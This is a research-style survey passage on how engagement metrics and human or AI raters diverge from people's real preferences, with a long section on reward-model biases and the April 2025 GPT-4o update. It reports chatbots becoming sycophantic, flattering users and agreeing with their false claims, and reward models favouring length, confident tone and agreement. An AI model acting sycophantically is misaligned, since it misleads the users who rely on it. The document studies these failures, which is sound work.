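net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user visits only if the net value is not negative. A higher p increases the first quantity and reduces the second. Suppose v is 3 and W is 1:

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
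| Harder to stop watching | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell the second and third rows apart. Both changes double the length, but one doubles the value to the user and the other halves it. If the platform keeps increasing p, visits grow longer until p reaches 0.8, where the user gets nothing out of them. Beyond that point the user stops coming and engagement drops to zero, which is how the authors explain heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts.

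Some moreishness can benefit the user if the more tempting items are also more valuable. Suppose v is 3 + 2p instead of 3, with q still at 0.5. The net value then rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, and falls after that. The longest visits come when p is about 0.88, and they are again worth nothing to the user.

The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it treats their behaviour as their preference. Removing the profit motive would therefore not solve the problem. The paper suggests asking users how long they had wanted to stay. In the second row of the table, the user saw four items and wanted to see all of them. In the third row, the user also saw four but wanted to see only two. The number of extra items, two, equals p/(1 − p), so p is two thirds.

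This is a theory, and its numbers illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how common it is. It also assumes that the user's reflective side knows what is good for them, which the sceptic about polite answers rejects.

### Twitter's ranking and what its users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. The users then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see such tweets. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the users' own decisions about whom to follow.

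Tweets chosen by the ranking expressed more anger than the most recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24 each), and they left readers feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

Overall, users rated the ranking's tweets slightly higher than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it chose lower, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with tweets in date order. The ranking therefore kept people on the site longer while showing them political tweets that they said they wanted less.

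The researchers also simulated a ranking by users' stated wishes, keeping the ten best-rated of the roughly twenty tweets that each user had rated. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ones Twitter had chosen. The drawback was that partisanship fell almost entirely because the new selection contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. It was less hostile than Twitter's selection towards the user's own side, but about as hostile towards the other side. Users' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two selections.

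Agan and colleagues found that the engagement ranking favoured people's own racial or religious group, while their stated wishes did not. Milli and colleagues found that people's stated wishes did favour their own political side. They suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, unlike the reflexes in Agan's theory. If so, slowing people down would remove some biases but not others.

The increase in content from users' own side may be smaller on a real platform. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, and half of them came from Twitter's engagement ranking, so civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Many tweets also had equal ratings. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users saw no extra content from their own side. However, this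 version added the researchers' own criterion to users' stated wishes. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about each tweet takes more deliberation than scrolling.

### Ranking by survey answers

The obvious remedy is to ask users what they want and train on the answers, but few people answer. The Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those questions, which works out to less than one answer for every 10,000 views (Li, He and colleagues, 2026, *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*).

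Agan and colleagues propose using a small number of ratings to correct rankings based on clicks. A platform would collect ratings for some items and train a model to predict, from an item's features, the gap between its ratings and its clicks. It would then adjust the ranking of every item by the predicted gap. Nobody would need to record which group anyone belongs to, because the correction can use any proxies that let the ranking discriminate. The method assumes that the ratings are unbiased, so it would not remove a preference that people state openly, such as the political one on Twitter.

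Recent company trials also use a few survey answers to adjust a ranking that still depends mainly on behaviour. Kuaishou trained a separate part of its model on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" and used it to adjust the main ranking. In a seven-day test in two settings, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and viewing time rose by about 0.5%. But the question appeared only after a user had watched for seven seconds or seen half the video, so the answers left out videos that people abandoned immediately.

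Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a larger change. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matches their interests. When Meta's earlier rules for identifying interests indicated a match, viewers agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the answers raised this to 63.2%. Facebook now gives a modest boost to videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. In a test with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

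These results suggest that platforms can act on what people tell them without losing engagement. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because both companies judged success partly by the same survey question they had trained on and partly by engagement, which Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed can rise while users become worse off. Neither company reported whether the new ranking changed how often people saw posts from other racial, religious or political groups, so the trials don't test for the biases that Agan and Milli found.

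The choice of survey question also matters. In *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 conference paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three questions by how well the answers predicted whether a user would return the next day. Asking whether a video was worth the user's time, or matched the user's interests, did not significantly improve the prediction. Asking "How likely or unlikely are you to return" for more posts like this one raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. When the researchers built this question into the ranking of a large platform, visits per user rose by 0.03% and likes by 0.17% over 14 days, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

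The answers overlapped little with clicks, likes and other engagement signals, so they added information. But the researchers selected the question because it predicted something the platform wants. Someone who regrets the hours they spend on an app but expects to spend more tomorrow could truthfully answer "very likely".

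## Reward models and the habits of human raters

Unlike people scrolling through a feed, paid raters of chatbot answers know they are judging and have instructions to follow. The usual criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, though some instructions include fewer. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, picked the more helpful of two answers as if they had written the request themselves. Such criteria don't include length, bullet points, bold type, a confident tone or agreement with the user, yet reward models often give higher scores to answers with these features. The raters sometimes favoured these features too, but not always.

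### Early evidence on confidence and agreement

The first careful measurements used chatbots that companies have since replaced. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 answers, and another group to score the same answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. They estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and that factual errors lowered it much less. Voters on the comparison website LMArena also dislike such refusals.

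In a second experiment, the researchers told chatbots to answer either cautiously or with authority, and checked a sample of the answers for errors themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive answers. The cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers marked more errors in them. Assertiveness also correlated with the quality score, at 0.68. The correlation proves little by itself, since good answers may sound more assured, but the miscounted errors show that tone misled the raters. Telling them to reward accuracy would not fix this, because they were already looking for errors.

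Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistakes. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from the HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, then fitted a regression to predict which answer the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, although truthfulness also raised an answer's chance of being chosen. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

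The researchers also wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also chose the correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold these misconceptions themselves and could not look anything up, so they probably chose the sycophantic answers because they found them convincing, not because they felt flattered.

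### Length, lists and bold type

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted how often formatting appeared in preferred and rejected answers. Some of the preferences were human votes from Chatbot Arena (later called LMArena), where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The others were made by GPT-4, the judge in the AlpacaEval benchmark.

| | Human votes: preferred / rejected | GPT-4's choices: preferred / rejected |
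|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 |
| Answers with bold type | 7.6% / 4.5% | 42.8% / 16.8% |
| Answers with a list | 38.8% / 31.7% | 61.7% / 50.0% |

These counts can't show that formatting won the votes, because the two answers usually came from different chatbots, and the better chatbot may also have written longer answers with more lists. Zhang and colleagues therefore made 200 pairs of answers for each type of formatting, identical except that one answer had that formatting removed. GPT-4 favoured the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, and five of the six open models they tested did so at least 77% of the time. They didn't run this test on people, so it shows a bias only in the models.

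A reward model can pick up a bias toward lists from very few examples. Researchers removed every answer containing a list from a training set, and the resulting reward model chose lists 51% of the time, close to neutral. They then added pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list and nothing else could explain the choice. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, or roughly 500 pairs, the model chose lists 77.5% of the time.

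Naming the criteria may reduce format bias. For another dataset, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 scored each answer separately on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the average score decided the label. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format bias in UltraFeedback and suggest that the separate scores were the reason. Their figures support this for bold type, which was nearly as common in rejected answers as in preferred ones, but not for lists, which were about 24% more common in preferred answers, the same proportion as in AlpacaEval.

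### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for it in one older reward model and four newer ones at or near the top of a public ranking. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they prepared a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a padded version of the correct answer (about 480 words). An unbiased model should choose the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded. The older model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models chose it less often, apparently because their developers had overcorrected and taught them to penalise length.

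A confident tone still affects the models' scores. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored wrong answers lower when those answers expressed doubt.

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time, and the older model did worst. Two newer models that different developers trained from the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did so 31% and 58% of the time. Two models of the same size that shared a training method but not a base model did so 31% and 24% of the time. The preference data and training method therefore seem to have mattered more than the base model, although the question sets differed slightly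 because each model was tested only on questions it could answer correctly.

The researchers reduced the length and confidence biases by finding the pattern of internal activity that went with each feature and subtracting it. The same method did not work for sycophancy, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a strong reward model and subtracted points for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and made more errors on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Length and confidence both correlate somewhat with quality, and when a model can no longer gain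 points from one, training favors the other more strongly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a sycophantic chatbot involved users' ratings as well as trained reward models. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

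One of the update's several changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. OpenAI described this explanation as an early assessment, and its account includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs data.

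OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the company had no pre-release test for it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to finding sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of user approval as the new reward signal, much as St George's had checked its program against the panel it was imitating. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

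### How training amplifies a mild preference

Raters need only a slight preference for agreement to produce a very agreeable chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how this happens. Suppose a user states something false, and a language model agrees with a probability of p before it is trained with a reward model. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores d points more than every correction. Training then changes the probability of agreement to

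p·e^(βd) / (p·e^(βd) + 1 − p)

where β measures how hard training pushes the language model towards high scores. If raters choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a d of about 0.5. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 29% of the time if β is 1, and 65% of the time if β is 4. The raters' preference is the same in both cases. If the model never agreed with false statements to begin with, p is zero and training has nothing to amplify.

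Real reward models also reward accuracy, so the outcome depends on which answers score highest overall. Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased while Claude 2 was being trained with a reward model, but others did not. Sycophancy was present before that training began, so the reward model cannot have been its only cause.

### Do raters want agreement?

A rater who prefers an answer that agrees with the user may be right to do so, because the user's claim may be valid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model to judge the validity of the user's claims and rate how strongly each answer agreed with them, in about 42,000 examples from three datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed with the user more than the other answer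 did, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was appropriate. In Community Alignment, a dataset built to study differences in values across five countries, it was weak everywhere. Only Chatbot Arena showed a large preference for answers that validated users who were wrong about morals or relationships. Its voters were real users, many presumably reading replies to their own messages, whereas the HH-RLHF crowdworkers were playing the part of a user. That may explain the difference, and it would fit OpenAI's suspicion of its thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. But the datasets also contain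 different claims and answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who voted.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement with users even when raters choose sensibly. If most users' claims are valid, agreement with the user usually predicts which answer a rater will choose, and a reward model that can't tell valid claims from invalid ones may favor agreement with both. The Meta researchers raise this possibility but did not train reward models on the three datasets to test it.

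Instructions can introduce sycophancy too, particularly where developers have replaced human raters with a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers picked 20 such values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy, then trained copies of a small language model on rubrics that emphasised either one of the values or its opposite. Copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. Another 20 values, picked at random, had no consistent effect, so the experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can increase sycophancy,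 but not that most do.

Good instructions don't guarantee good labels. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's model Gemma used Anthropic's constitution for Claude to choose between answers. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### Five features that people and reward models judge differently

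In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models simply copy people's tastes by having models and people judge the same pairs of answers. They studied five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite the answers to produce *counterfactual pairs*, two versions that differ mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The judges were crowdworkers for every feature except vagueness, which the researchers judged themselves because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research.

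The four reward models in the study were all trained on the same public preference dataset. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, whereas people chose it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, and people chose them about as often. Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, which the paper calls the miscalibration rate. For jargon and vagueness, the rate was over 50%, which is worse than chance.

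Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly each feature's presence correlated with a response being chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. People on average slightly disliked these features when nothing else changed, but the reward model clearly favoured them.

The training data may partly explain the gap. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the answers contained jargon, raters preferred it 54.4% of the time. Ordinary answers with technical terms may often be more expert, but rewriting an answer to include those terms doesn't add expertise. Length can mislead a reward model in a similar way. Suppose raters care only about accuracy, and the longer of two answers is more accurate in 60% of pairs. They will then choose the longer answer 60% of the time, and a reward model that can count words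 but can't check facts will learn to score it about 0.4 points higher. Žliobaitė's model came to give education too much weight in the same way, except that here the model rewards an irrelevant feature because it is correlated with a legitimate criterion. Some of the gap may also reflect differences between raters, since different people judged the rewritten pairs and labelled the training data.

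The researchers then retrained the models on contrastive examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, rewrote the rejected answer to add it, and left that answer labeled as rejected. With 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with the feature (points) | Change in miscalibration (points, 95% confidence interval) |
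|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| List formatting | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, the only features for which the interval excludes zero. The largest gain was on the feature the researchers had judged themselves. For lists and sycophancy, miscalibration may have increased. The models had not been choosing either feature more often than people did, so training them to avoid it moved them further from people's choices. A developer who used this method on every suspected bias, without first asking people what they preferred, could make a reward model worse.

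### Values from the base model

A reward model can also inherit preferences from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. They asked value-laden questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores the models gave to one-word answers. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Before reward training, the underlying language models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

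The ten models had different training histories, so Christian and colleagues also trained two reward models of their own, one on Llama 3.2 3B and the other on Gemma 2 2B. They used the same 77,000 preference pairs and the same settings for both, and tested them after every 1,000 training steps. The gap between the two was widest at the start and narrowed over the first few tests, but it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed.

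They repeated the comparison with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data reduced the gap. About 100,000 pairs seemed necessary to bring the Llama and Gemma models close together. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another team's Llama and Gemma reward models remained far apart after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

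Both models learned from identical labels, so the raters can't be responsible for the difference between them. The experiment does not show which model is closer to the raters' own values, or whether either is close to them. It also used one-word answers and mainly two groups of values, so the figure of 100,000 pairs may not apply to other biases.

### Sorting a bias by its source

A bias in a reward model can come from the raters, their instructions, the responses they saw or the model itself. An auditor can separate these sources by varying one and holding the others fixed.

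| Possible source | What to compare | Result that points to this source | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater | People's choices between answers that differ only in the feature | People favour the feature | List formatting |
| The instructions | Choices by similar raters, between the same answers, under different instructions | The preference changes with the instructions | Rubrics for AI judges |
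| The responses shown | People's choices in ordinary training pairs and in pairs that differ only in the feature | People favour the feature only in the ordinary pairs | Jargon |
| The model itself | Reward models built on different base models with the same labels and settings | The reward models differ | Words about achievement or relationships |

A sensible first step is to give people and the reward model the same counterfactual pairs for each feature. If both score responses with the feature higher, the model may have learned the preference from the raters, and changing the raters' instructions will show whether the preference depends on those instructions. If only the model scores them higher, the likelier sources are the responses in the training data and the base model. A hundred pairs per feature are enough to detect a large difference, such as the one for length, but each percentage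 will have a margin of error of about ten points.

The people in this test should resemble the original raters and work under the same instructions. Otherwise a difference between the two groups can look like a fault in the model. For example, voters on Chatbot Arena tended to choose longer answers, while Bharadwaj's crowdworkers usually rejected padded ones. The voters may have wanted the extra content rather than the extra words, but the results could also differ because different people were judging different answers.

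A bias can have several sources at once. A model can become sycophantic because raters can't spot a persuasive falsehood, because the rubric discourages correction, and because most users in the training data happen to be right. Sycophancy can also arise after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 language models a short profile of the user just before the question, like one a chatbot with memory might receive, and inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points. An auditor who finds a chatbot flattering its users should therefore repeat the test without the stored profile before blaming the reward model.

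## Comparing the criteria evaluators state with those their decisions reveal

To trace a model's bias to its evaluators, an auditor has to know what they favour, and the evaluators' own accounts may be wrong. Psychologists have compared people's accounts of their judgments with the judgments themselves since the 1960s. Their main method is *policy capturing*, also known as judgment analysis, which uses regression on many decisions to estimate how much weight an evaluator gave each feature. In their Facebook audit, Agan and colleagues made a similar but looser comparison between users' ratings and the order of their feeds.

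### The procedure

1. Before seeing any cases, each evaluator writes down the criteria and divides 100 points among them.
2. The auditor builds cases in which the features vary independently, or samples real cases and measures how strongly the features go together. The features should include some that no evaluator listed, such as surname or university.
3. Each evaluator judges the cases, a few of which appear twice.
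4. The auditor fits a separate regression for each evaluator. In a pooled regression, an evaluator who favours a feature and one who dislikes it can cancel out.
5. The auditor compares the two sets of weights, then checks how well the regression predicts judgments that it was not fitted to.

Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, applied most of this procedure to two stockbrokers. One of them picked 11 factors from standard company reports, such as dividend yield and near-term prospects, and agreed to give each one two values, such as high and low. Slovic used a balanced set of 128 of the 2,048 possible combinations, and each broker spent about ten hours rating these imaginary companies from 1 to 9. The first broker had recruited the second as someone with a similar approach, but their ratings correlated at only 0.32. The first broker had given an elaborate reason for including each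 factor, but only six of the 11 had a statistically significant effect of their own on his ratings.

After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the factors. How well these stated weights matched the weights revealed by the ratings depends on how one measures the revealed weights. Good near-term prospects raised the first broker's average rating by 2.17 points and a good past year raised it by 0.43, a ratio of five to one. The two factors accounted for 33.4% and 1.3% of the variation in his ratings, a ratio of about 26 to one, because these shares depend on the square of the effect. His stated weights were very close to the weights based on effect size and far from those based on variation. Slovic took this as a reason to prefer effect size, assuming that experts should have some insight into their own weights. That reasoning would be circular in a test of insight, so an auditor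 should choose the measure before seeing the results.

The brokers also used some factors in combination. For the first broker, a high dividend yield counted in a company's favour when profit margins were falling and against it when they were rising. On average, yield barely affected his ratings, so a regression that left out the combination would suggest that he ignored it. When Slovic showed him the graph, he gave a sensible explanation, but people can explain a pattern they didn't know about until they saw it.

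### An unstated criterion hidden inside a stated one

Suppose an evaluator of job applicants says that test scores count for 60%, work experience for 40% and university prestige for nothing. An auditor standardises the features and the evaluator's scores to a variance of 1, then regresses the scores on the features. The weights are 0.45 for test scores, 0.20 for experience and 0.35 for prestige, so prestige matters more than experience in the evaluator's scoring.

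Now suppose the auditor never recorded prestige. It correlates 0.6 with test score, and neither feature correlates with experience. By the omitted-feature formula given earlier for Žliobaitė's example, the weight on test score becomes

0.45 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.66

and the weight on experience stays at 0.20.

| Weights | Test score | Experience | Prestige | Variation in the evaluator's scores explained |
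|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated by the evaluator | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 44% |
| Regression with all three features | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 55% |
| Regression without prestige | 0.66 | 0.20 | not recorded | 48% |

The regression without prestige leads to the wrong advice because it suggests that the evaluator relies too heavily on test scores, when the true weight on them is already lower than the stated one. The error is hard to detect from the fit, since leaving out prestige reduces the explained variation by only seven or eight percentage points. Even the evaluator's false account explains 44% of the variation.

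Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) describe the unexplained share as a measure of the judge's inconsistency, meaning variation unrelated to the features. In this example, part of it comes from prestige, which the evaluator used quite consistently. The repeated cases can help to separate inconsistency from the effect of missing features. If an evaluator gives a case nearly the same score both times but the regression predicts those scores badly, a feature or a combination of features is missing from the regression. Detecting a gap as small as the one in this example would take many repeats.

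Building cases in which prestige and test score vary independently avoids the problem, because the weight on test score stays at 0.45 whether or not the regression includes prestige. But the cases must still show the university, because an evaluator who doesn't see it has no chance to use it and will look impartial. The regression can only weigh recorded features, although software can now suggest others from the text of the cases.

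### How many cases are enough

Many studies count a feature as used only if its weight is statistically significant. Beckstead (2007), in *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis*, shows why this is a mistake. For standardised data, the standard error of a weight is

√[(1 − R²) / ((1 − r²)(m − k − 1))]

where m is the number of cases, k is the number of features, R² is the share of the judgments' variation that the regression explains, and r² is the share of this feature's variation that the other features predict. In the example above, the weight of 0.20 on experience has a standard error of about 0.13 with 30 cases. It is then 1.5 standard errors from zero, short of the 2.06 needed for significance, and an auditor would probably conclude that the evaluator ignores experience. With 100 cases the standard error falls to about 0.07 and the auditor would usually detect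 the weight.

This difficulty has arisen in real studies. In one that Beckstead re-examined, seven livestock judges rated the breeding quality of pigs. The researchers concluded that each judge used about 10 of 11 features when rating 128 written descriptions, but only about one when rating eight photographs twice each. They attributed the difference to correlations between features in real pigs. Beckstead recalculated the effects and found that many features were more strongly related to the ratings of the photographs than to those of the descriptions, but 16 ratings per judge were too few for these relationships to be statistically significant. In another study, 26 psychiatrists prescribing a drug appeared to use an average of 2.4, 1.9 or 1.0 symptoms, depending on the threshold for significance.

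An auditor who finds no statistically significant weight on surname could wrongly conclude that surname didn't influence the evaluator. The evaluator may just have judged too few cases for an effect to be detectable, so the auditor should report the range of weights consistent with the data.

### Why people's accounts differ from their decisions

According to Beckstead, researchers widely accept that people have rather poor insight into how much weight they give each criterion. In an influential 1971 review, Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that judges overestimate the importance of minor features and underestimate how much they rely on a few major ones.

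In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgments, and explain them by working out a plausible cause. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row, so differences in quality could not explain their choices. The pair on the far right was chosen by 40% of shoppers and the pair on the far left by 12%. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

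The Wikipedia article *Introspection illusion* lists the conditions under which Nisbett and Wilson thought such reports were likely to be accurate. These include that the influence is noticeable, that it seems a plausible cause and that little time has passed. An applicant's surname does not seem a plausible reason to reject a good application, so evaluators' reports may be least reliable for the criteria that an auditor most needs to find.

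People can also adjust their criteria to suit a candidate. In *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005), participants assessed a man or a woman for the job of police chief. One version of the applicant was streetwise and the other had more formal education. Participants rated whichever strengths the man had as more important for the job, though they did not credit him with better qualifications. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants favoured the woman. In a further experiment, participants who committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender did not discriminate.

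An auditor who asked these participants for their reasons after each decision would have found no gap between their stated criteria and their choices, because they had changed the criteria to fit the choice. The gap would show up in a regression over many cases. If an evaluator values education only when the man has it, and street experience only when he has that, neither criterion has a stable weight and gender predicts the choice.

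This is why the procedure asks for criteria first. But committing to criteria may make evaluators fairer during the audit than they were when they produced a model's training labels. To check for this, the auditor can ask a randomly chosen half of the evaluators for criteria before they judge and the other half afterwards, then compare the two groups' judgments. The auditor can also run regressions on the original decisions, though features in real cases are usually correlated.

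A poor match between stated and revealed weights can also come from how the weights are measured. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such a comparison involves two attempts to recover a judge's policy, one statistical and one based on the judge's description, and that either can fail.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, found a way to estimate how much of the mismatch comes from measurement. In four studies of about 200 people each, participants chose among imaginary high schools that differed in seven features, such as graduation rate. They then stated what percentage of their decisions depended on each feature. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights revealed by their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54, and parents of teenagers did no better than a mixed group. The stated and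 revealed weights predicted different choices 16% to 21% of the time.

The researchers also simulated participants who followed the stated weights exactly. In the first study, these simulated participants scored only 0.79, because 14 choices are too few to recover anyone's weights precisely. The real participants' score of 0.52 is therefore better compared with 0.79 than with 1. Even 0.79 is a somewhat demanding standard, because real people can know their weights and still apply them inconsistently.

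### Evidence that people know their own weights

Some people can recognise their weights even if they can't state them. Beckstead describes two studies by Reilly and Doherty, who showed students the weights that regressions had estimated for several judges and asked them to pick out their own. Seven of 11 students succeeded in the first study and 35 of 77 in the second. Reilly and Doherty suggested that people may have insight but not know how to express it. But Beckstead points out that the researchers had replaced every non-significant weight with zero, and most students said they had looked for the pattern of zeros. A different significance threshold would have produced a different pattern and perhaps a different result.

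A study of 32 doctors, also described by Beckstead, suggests that people claim too many criteria more often than too few. The doctors made prescribing decisions in 100 cases with 13 features. Features a doctor called unimportant had no significant weight in that doctor's decisions. But so did some features that doctors called important, though the effects of some of these may have been too small to detect. If this pattern were general, unstated criteria would be rare. The result may not extend to criteria that people would be embarrassed to admit, such as a patient's or applicant's ethnic origin.

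Morris, Carlson and colleagues give the strongest reply to the pessimists in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They argue that studies from the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds them up. In their own studies, people made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, described by nine features, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers fitted several models of choice to each person's decisions. Only 40% of participants weighed and added all the features, while the rest took shortcuts such as considering a single feature. The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Without the people who had used only one feature, which is easy to report, the figures were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. A sample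 of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44 for the homes.

The researchers also paid observers to study another person's choices and estimate that person's weights. The observers' correlations were 0.17 lower than the choosers' for homes and 0.25 lower for films, although the observers had seen all the choices and earned more for accurate estimates. The choosers therefore knew something about their own weights that the observers did not infer from the choices.

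These correlations and those of Cash and Oppenheimer measure different things. Morris and colleagues checked whether each person's nine reported weights correlated with that person's nine fitted weights. Cash and Oppenheimer checked, for each feature, whether the people who claimed to weight it heavily were the ones who did. If everyone cares most about graduation rates and says so, each person's list will look accurate even if nobody can report how they differ from other people. An auditor who wants to know which members of a panel rely on prestige needs the kind of accuracy Cash and Oppenheimer measured.

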